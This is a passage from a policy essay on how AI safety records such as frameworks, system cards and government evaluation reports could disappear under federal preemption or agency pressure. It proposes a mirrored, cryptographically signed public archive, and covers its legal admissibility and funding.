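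Congress is the greater danger to both laws because it could preempt them. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress did so, developers would be free to take down the frameworks and system cards already online, and the duty to keep redacted passages would probably end as well. Researchers should therefore copy the published documents while companies are still required to produce them, although this will not preserve the redacted passages.

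A provision meant to reduce paperwork creates a subtler risk. California's emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer may then follow that rule instead, even if it requires no report to California. New York copied the provision but requires developers to send its office a copy of every report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. California should add the same requirement, because New York would still have its copies if a federal agency suppressed the originals.

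Both laws also depend on the officials who enforce them. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and New York's Act rules out private lawsuits. An attorney general who loses interest could collect no fines even though every duty remained law. California also gets a new governor in January 2027, who can choose a new head for the Office of Emergency Services.

The EU's law is harder to repeal. The Commission would have to propose repeal, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. But they agreed on the Omnibus within two years of the Act's entry into force, and postponed the ten-year retention rule before it took effect. Another delay seems more likely than repeal. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger supervisory role (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). This should make enforcement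 more consistent, but it puts more of the responsibility in one institution. The code of practice is the least secure part, because a company can withdraw its signature without legislative approval.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated the year's first serious federal proposal. The draft would have preempted the state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

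Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. As introduced, it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Audits would improve the record, because neither state law requires an outsider to check what a developer publishes. The sponsors' summary, as Ripon Advance relays it, gives no retention period for the cards, audits or reports.

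Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Congress could also require government testing or approval before a model's release. The agency in charge would then have a file on each important model containing far more than a system card does. The Federal Records Act and FOIA would apply to these files, with the usual exemptions for company secrets. But if Congress gave the work to the Commerce Department, the files would be held by the department that removed CAISI's testing announcement in May, under a Secretary who answers to the President. Unless the law set a deadline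 for publishing the results or required copies to be sent to a body outside the executive branch, it could produce much better evidence about AI risk without letting the public see any more of it. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

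## A mirrored, tamper-evident archive for AI safety records

Neither the Federal Records Act nor California's SB 53 keeps old safety documents in public view, and web archives have a copy only if a crawler visited in time. A small independent archive could close much of this gap with existing technology. It would need little storage, since ten thousand documents averaging 10 megabytes each total 100 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

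Zhu's collection of safety frameworks, built to measure silent revision, is the closest thing to such an archive. It stores each file with a hash, a plain-text version and a note of its source, and Zenodo, a public research repository, holds a second copy. But Zhu left out system cards and model cards, and a collection made for one study goes out of date unless somebody keeps adding to it.

### What the archive has to survive

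| Threat | Main defence | What the defence can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher deletes or edits a document | Dated captures, made before anyone complains | Recover a version that came and went between two visits |
| An agency withholds a finished report | A public list of expected documents, and sealed deposits | Get the text without the agency's help or a court order |
| A court orders a custodian to remove a copy | Copies held under other countries' laws | Keep the document available from that custodian |
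| A custodian runs out of money | Complete copies elsewhere, from which a new custodian can start | Help if every custodian has the same funder |
| A forger presents a false copy | Signatures and a public log | Show that a genuine report is accurate |

The LOCKSS founders' *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* ranks insider attack as the top threat to digital preservation. The lecture was referring to government databases, but an archive has insiders too. An administrator who could log in to every copy could do more damage than most hackers, so nobody should be able to change the files of more than one custodian.

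### From capture to checking

The routine has six steps:

1. *List.* Staff keep a public list of the documents that ought to exist, using laws, company promises, announcements and new model releases.
2. *Capture.* Software saves each web page and any PDF or data file attached to it.
3. *Sign.* The archive hashes each capture and signs the hash, and an outside service adds a timestamp.
4. *Log.* The archive enters the signed hash in a transparency log that independent witnesses check.
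5. *Copy.* Custodians in several countries each receive the complete files.
6. *Check.* Software revisits the original addresses every day, and each custodian regularly recomputes the hashes of its own copies.

The list comes first because crawlers and logs cannot identify documents that never reached them. Zhu used company pages, announcements and the Internet Archive to establish which versions had existed before downloading any. Without that list, Zhu would not have known that three versions were missing.

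Daily visits matter because some pages don't last long. A crawler that visits every day will catch a page that is online for six days. One that visits every 30 days has a 20% chance of catching it, and one that visits every 90 days has about a 7% chance.

*WACZ Signing and Verification*, published by Webrecorder, which makes web archiving software, describes how to sign the captures. WACZ is a file format that bundles archived pages with an index and a list of hashes. According to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives*, the list covers everything in the bundle. The archive hashes the list and signs the result with the certificate for its own web domain, and a timestamp service then signs that signature. Webrecorder also allows anonymous signatures, which show that nobody has changed the file since signing, but readers need other evidence to learn who signed it. The Harvard Library Innovation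 Lab offers a smaller program that does the signing and timestamping.

An archive's signature on a captured page shows only that the archive claims to have received it. A secure connection assures visitors that a page comes from the named website, but it doesn't give them a signature they can show to anyone else, so a dishonest archive could invent a page and sign it. To guard against this, at least two custodians should capture each document separately, from their own computers, and sign what they received. If their copies differ, either a custodian is lying or the website is sending different text to different visitors.

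The custodians should differ in funding and software as well as country. CLOCKSS, the closed LOCKSS network for journals, already spreads its copies over six countries. If each of five custodians had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, all five would fail in the same year about once in three million years. Real failures aren't independent, because one software flaw or cancelled grant can affect several custodians at once. The calculation therefore mostly shows how much protection the archive loses when its custodians share a weakness.

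The LOCKSS founders also advise making it easy to find some copies but hard to find all of them. A public archive could do this by advertising most of its mirrors and keeping one or two copies offline at undisclosed locations.

### The testing page of 5 May 2026

If this archive had been running when the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements, its custodians in the United States, Canada and Germany would each have saved the announcement on 5 May, both from the department's website and from NIST's.

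The saved files don't match exactly, because NIST's version has a government banner and a feedback box, and the department's site has different menus. The archive therefore logs one hash for the complete page and another for the text of the announcement alone. For the text hashes to match, the custodians have to extract the text with the same program and record which version they used. The text hashes match, the log issues a receipt, and by evening the witnesses have signed a tree head that includes the entry.

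The software comes back every day. It compares the text and doesn't just look for an error code, so the department's later redirect would not have fooled it. By 12 May, a week after the announcement, the people involved could prove the following:

| Who | Could prove | Could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| A reader with a copy | The text is the one the custodians logged on 5 May | The announcement was true |
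| The archive | The day the department's page stopped working, and whether NIST's copy stayed up | Who ordered the removal, or why |
| The Commerce Department | A doctored copy differs from the logged text | The page never existed |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI | What the government had said in public about the agreements | The terms of the agreements |
| A member of Congress | The government had claimed more than 40 completed evaluations | What the evaluations found |

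If someone circulated a version on 12 May that claimed "more than 400" evaluations, it would not match the hash from 5 May, and the forger could not add it to a tree head that witnesses had already signed. To deny the real text, the department would have to claim that three custodians in three countries had invented the same page on the same day.

The text survived without the archive, which would have added mainly dates and proof. The saved text also names the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies through which government evaluators give feedback, so a FOIA requester could ask for that group's records by name.

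### Reports that never appear

Outsiders could tell from NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations that reports were missing, but not which ones. If CAISI, as the centre is now called, gave every evaluation a serial number at the start, readers who saw numbers 41, 42 and 44 could ask what had happened to 43. The centre would have to assign the number before it had results, or officials could number only the reports they meant to publish.

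Numbering already exposes some missing entries in the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software flaws. A company sometimes mentions a flaw's CVE number in a security notice before the catalogue has an entry for it. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* links to a form for reporting these "Reserved But Public" numbers.

A gap in the serial numbers doesn't prove that a record was withheld, because a test may have been cancelled or a reserved number never used. Zhu never treated a gap in version numbers as evidence of a missing framework, which was sensible because companies could number their documents however they liked. Serial numbers are much more informative if the agency must mark each one as published, withheld, unfinished or cancelled.

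*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies a similar idea to evaluators in general. It asks them to say whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and to mention any hashes of plans they registered privately before testing. An evaluator who has logged such a hash would find it harder to drop an inconvenient test.

The archive can detect some missing company records without the companies' cooperation. California requires covered developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, so a release without one means a record is missing. Outsiders can't use this method for models that a company tests but never releases.

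### Corrections without overwriting

The archive should add each correction as a new version and keep the old one. Publishers need to correct mistakes, and treating every correction as suspicious would discourage them from doing so. If NIST found a wrong score in its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, it would publish a new version. The archive would log that version under the same title and show it first, with a link to the old one.

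The archive can also mark every difference between two versions. Zhu examined one pair of Anthropic frameworks, versions 3.0 and 3.1, for which the company had published such a marked-up copy. The copy showed all five material changes. Someone who read only Anthropic's other accounts of the revision would have missed two of them, or at least not learned what had changed. But a marked-up copy doesn't distinguish changes to commitments from changes to punctuation, so Zhu argues that the law should also make developers list each change to a commitment. The archive could publish its own list in the meantime, though readers would have to trust its staff to judge which changes were material.

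### Sealed deposits

An agency that logs the hash of an unpublished report can later prove it hasn't rewritten the report, but a hash of the text alone can reveal the text if it is short or predictable. If the text were only a rating of "low", "medium" or "high", anyone could hash the three words and see which one matched.

A *commitment* avoids this by including a long random number, or *salt*:

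c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the report, r is the salt, ‖ joins the two, and c is the hash that goes in the log. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs: *hiding*, meaning c reveals nothing about m, and *binding*, meaning nobody can feasibly produce a different text that fits the same c. To open the deposit, the agency publishes m and r, and readers recompute the hash.

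CAISI could have done this during the pause in June 2026. Readers of any report released after the pause could then have checked whether someone had softened it in the meantime. But a commitment doesn't preserve the report itself, so a deposit also needs an encrypted copy outside the agency. The archive could split the key among five custodians so that any three, but no fewer, could open the file on an agreed date.

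Classified reports are harder to deposit, because US officials could not lawfully give foreign librarians the means to read them. A congressional body with cleared staff, such as GAO, could keep the text while the public log held the cryptographic commitment. The larger problem is that officials who want to suppress a report have no reason to deposit it. Sealed deposits therefore work best when every report is routinely deposited on the day it is finished, which would probably require a law.

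### When the law requires deletion

An incident report may name a patient or a child. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for some archiving in the public interest, and an append-only log seems incompatible with that right. The archive therefore keeps personal data out of the log, which contains only the salted hash. The custodians hold the text and the salt separately, and every custodian deletes both if the law requires deletion.

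The hash that remains after deletion keeps the rest of the log checkable. Without the salt, nobody can test guessed names or addresses against it, as they could if a short record had been hashed without a salt. Regulators might still argue that the hash is personal data, but it's hard to see how anyone could use it against the person. The method depends on every custodian deleting the salt, including those with offline copies.

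An official embarrassed by a report could make a privacy request in bad faith to get it deleted. The archive should therefore log each deletion with its date, its legal basis and, where the law allows, who asked for it. In most cases the archive can remove a name and keep the report.

### Software that exists in 2026

The best foundation for the log is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The Internet Engineering Task Force published its main standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) generalises Certificate Transparency from web certificates to signed statements about anything. A publisher signs a statement, and a log service checks the signature, records the statement and returns a receipt that people can verify without contacting the service. If a document is too large or sensitive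 to send, the publisher can register only its hash. A correction is a new statement about the same subject.

SCITT requires a log service to record in the log its own rules for accepting statements, which would be especially useful against political pressure. If an operator changed its rules to stop accepting documents from one publisher, everyone could see the change. The operator could still break its own rules and ignore a submission, so publishers and archives should use more than one service.

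A service whose signing key has been stolen is allowed to roll its log back to a point before the theft. This is reasonable after a real theft, but an operator under pressure could falsely claim one to drop recent entries. Registering each document with two services and keeping the receipts would expose this.

The standard's worked examples all concern software, and Birkholz and colleagues limit its formal scope to that field but say the design suits others. There seems to be no agreed standard for describing a system card or a government evaluation in SCITT's format. Related documents were also unfinished in late 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the specification for how programs communicate with a log service was still with the editors, and a draft on one type of receipt was due for a decision on 17 December.

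Signing tools for AI models are further along. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any size or format. It can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online login and records it in a public log, so signers don't have to guard a secret key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user checks a model by giving the identity that supposedly signed it and the login provider that vouches for that identity.

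These tools are meant to stop hackers. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* explores using Sigstore for open models to guard against attackers who replace a model with malware. A developer could also use the tools to sign a statement containing the hashes of its model and system card. Anyone with an open-weight model could then confirm that they had the right card, which is often impossible today. This doesn't work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because outsiders can't hash it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) discusses future tamper-proof records of other information about a model.

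### Recording how a test was run

A signed report can still misstate what happened in the test. Some researchers want the computer to certify the result using a *secure enclave*. This is a protected area of a chip that encrypts whatever it processes, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software inside the enclave.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The developer and the auditor each send in encrypted files, the enclave runs the test, and it produces a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. That statement is meant to go in a transparency log. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts for each of three tests and compared the cost with ordinary computing:

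| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens (word pieces) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |

According to the paper's summary, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because it matches the cost of the processor without an enclave relative to the graphics chip. By the table's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics chip, and the enclave slowed the processor by only a tenth.

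Newer graphics chips also have enclaves. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. The setup hid the questions from Google and the model from the testers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, citing earlier work on the hardware. If that figure holds for larger models, the overhead will not be much of an objection.

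Everyone still has to trust the chip makers, whose lowest-level software is secret, and the rest of the software in the enclave. The usual argument is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to cheat. In this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the testers relied more heavily on the chip makers and their own checks of the software. The enclave also shuts down after the test, so an archive has to save the signed statement and the results separately.

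Much evaluation software has no protection against tampering. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, still produces unsigned reports, which anyone handling them could edit. Its designers plan to add hashes and signatures. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends sending signed results straight to an append-only log, so that later deletions could be detected. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes durable receipts for an AI system's policy decisions, but it calls them local evidence and includes no public log. A company could use such receipts to investigate a failure, but outsiders would have to trust the company to produce them.

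### Objections to permanent records

A permanent archive will preserve false reports along with accurate ones. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, registering a statement proves only that its issuer made it. A company wrongly blamed for an accident could have the accusation stored in five countries for decades. Attaching the correction to the original helps, but people will still pass around the original without it. The archive can reduce the harm by concentrating on what agencies and developers publish about their own work and treating accusations from third parties more cautiously. It could also hide a thoroughly discredited report from search engines and leave it available on request. Deleting the report would make it harder to show who had spread the false claim and when they withdrew it.

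Dangerous details are a more serious problem. A government report might accidentally include a working attack, and the agency could not recall it from custodians in several countries. The archive would copy only documents that were already public, so other people might have the text, but a permanent, well-organised copy could make it easier to find. The custodians therefore need a way to restrict a document quickly.

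Any such procedure also gives officials a way to suppress an embarrassing report by calling it dangerous. A workable compromise is to let one custodian suspend public access for 30 days if given a specific reason, with the suspension recorded in the log, and to require a majority of custodians to extend it. They could release a redacted version in the meantime. Custodians would sometimes suspend access to a harmless report or release a dangerous one. A mistaken suspension is easier to repair than a mistaken release, which is a reason to make suspending access easy and extending the suspension hard.

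An archived copy also lacks official authority. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether the government still stands by its assessment, which a hash can't show. The archive should label withdrawn guidance clearly and never present itself as the issuing agency. For historical questions, such as what the agency said on a given day, the archived copy may be better evidence than the agency's current website.

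In US federal courts, Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists items that a party can introduce without calling a witness to show that they are genuine. Rule 902(14), in force since December 2017, covers data copied from a device or file if a qualified person certifies it through "a process of digital identification", which usually means matching hashes. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, the rule removes the need for costly expert testimony at trial.

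Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) fits copies that pass from one custodian to another, because someone can compare the hashes. It fits the original capture less well, because the archive never had the file on the agency's server to compare with. For that step, the archive could use Rule 902(13), which covers records made by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. A staff member would certify how the crawler works under Rule 902(13), and then certify under Rule 902(14) that the hashes of later copies match. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* discusses both rules.

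Neither rule requires a judge to believe the document. The party offering it must notify the other side, which can still argue that its statements are hearsay or that someone else put the text on the website. Courts outside the federal system have their own rules. Both rules also require a person who can sign a certificate, so the archive must employ someone who understands its old software for as long as people may need its records in court.

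### Who pays

The CVE programme nearly stopped in April 2025 for lack of a contract. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it with money from the Department of Homeland Security, and warned on 15 April that its contract would expire the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), the contract had brought in about $40 million the year before. The existing list of flaws would have stayed online, but MITRE would have stopped adding to it, and a list without the latest flaws is of little use to people defending networks.

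The government extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's total value at $57.8 million. Some of the programme's board members had meanwhile announced a CVE Foundation, saying they had long worried about relying on one government sponsor. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that Luxembourg's computer emergency centre had launched a decentralised numbering system. The European Union's cybersecurity agency later launched one too.

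By March 2026 the immediate danger had passed. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that the programme had apparently moved from leftover money to a protected budget line, and the foundation was reconsidering its plans. But MITRE would not show the new contract even to the programme's own board, and a FOIA request for it had gone unanswered. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an attempt to write the government's role into law through the annual defence bill. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

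A government might pay for an AI archive just as reliably, but it would then be funding a record of what it had removed. AI developers have plenty of money but a different conflict of interest, since they may be happy for an old system card to disappear. CLOCKSS can rely on publishers for 70% of its income, with libraries providing the other 30%, because publishers generally want their articles preserved.

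The archive would be far cheaper than the CVE programme. The log would cost little to run, so most of the money would go on staff. At a rough guess, four or five people and their equipment would cost $1 million a year. A $25 million endowment could pay for that with withdrawals of 4% a year, and no later donor could threaten to cut off the archive's funding. Until someone gives that much, the archive could limit each funder to a fifth of its budget and hold a year's costs in reserve.

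The custodians should pay for their own storage, which is cheap enough for a university library. Then, if the central office closed, readers would still have every document it had collected. The list of expected documents and the capture software should also be public, so that one of the libraries could resume the daily visits within a few days.
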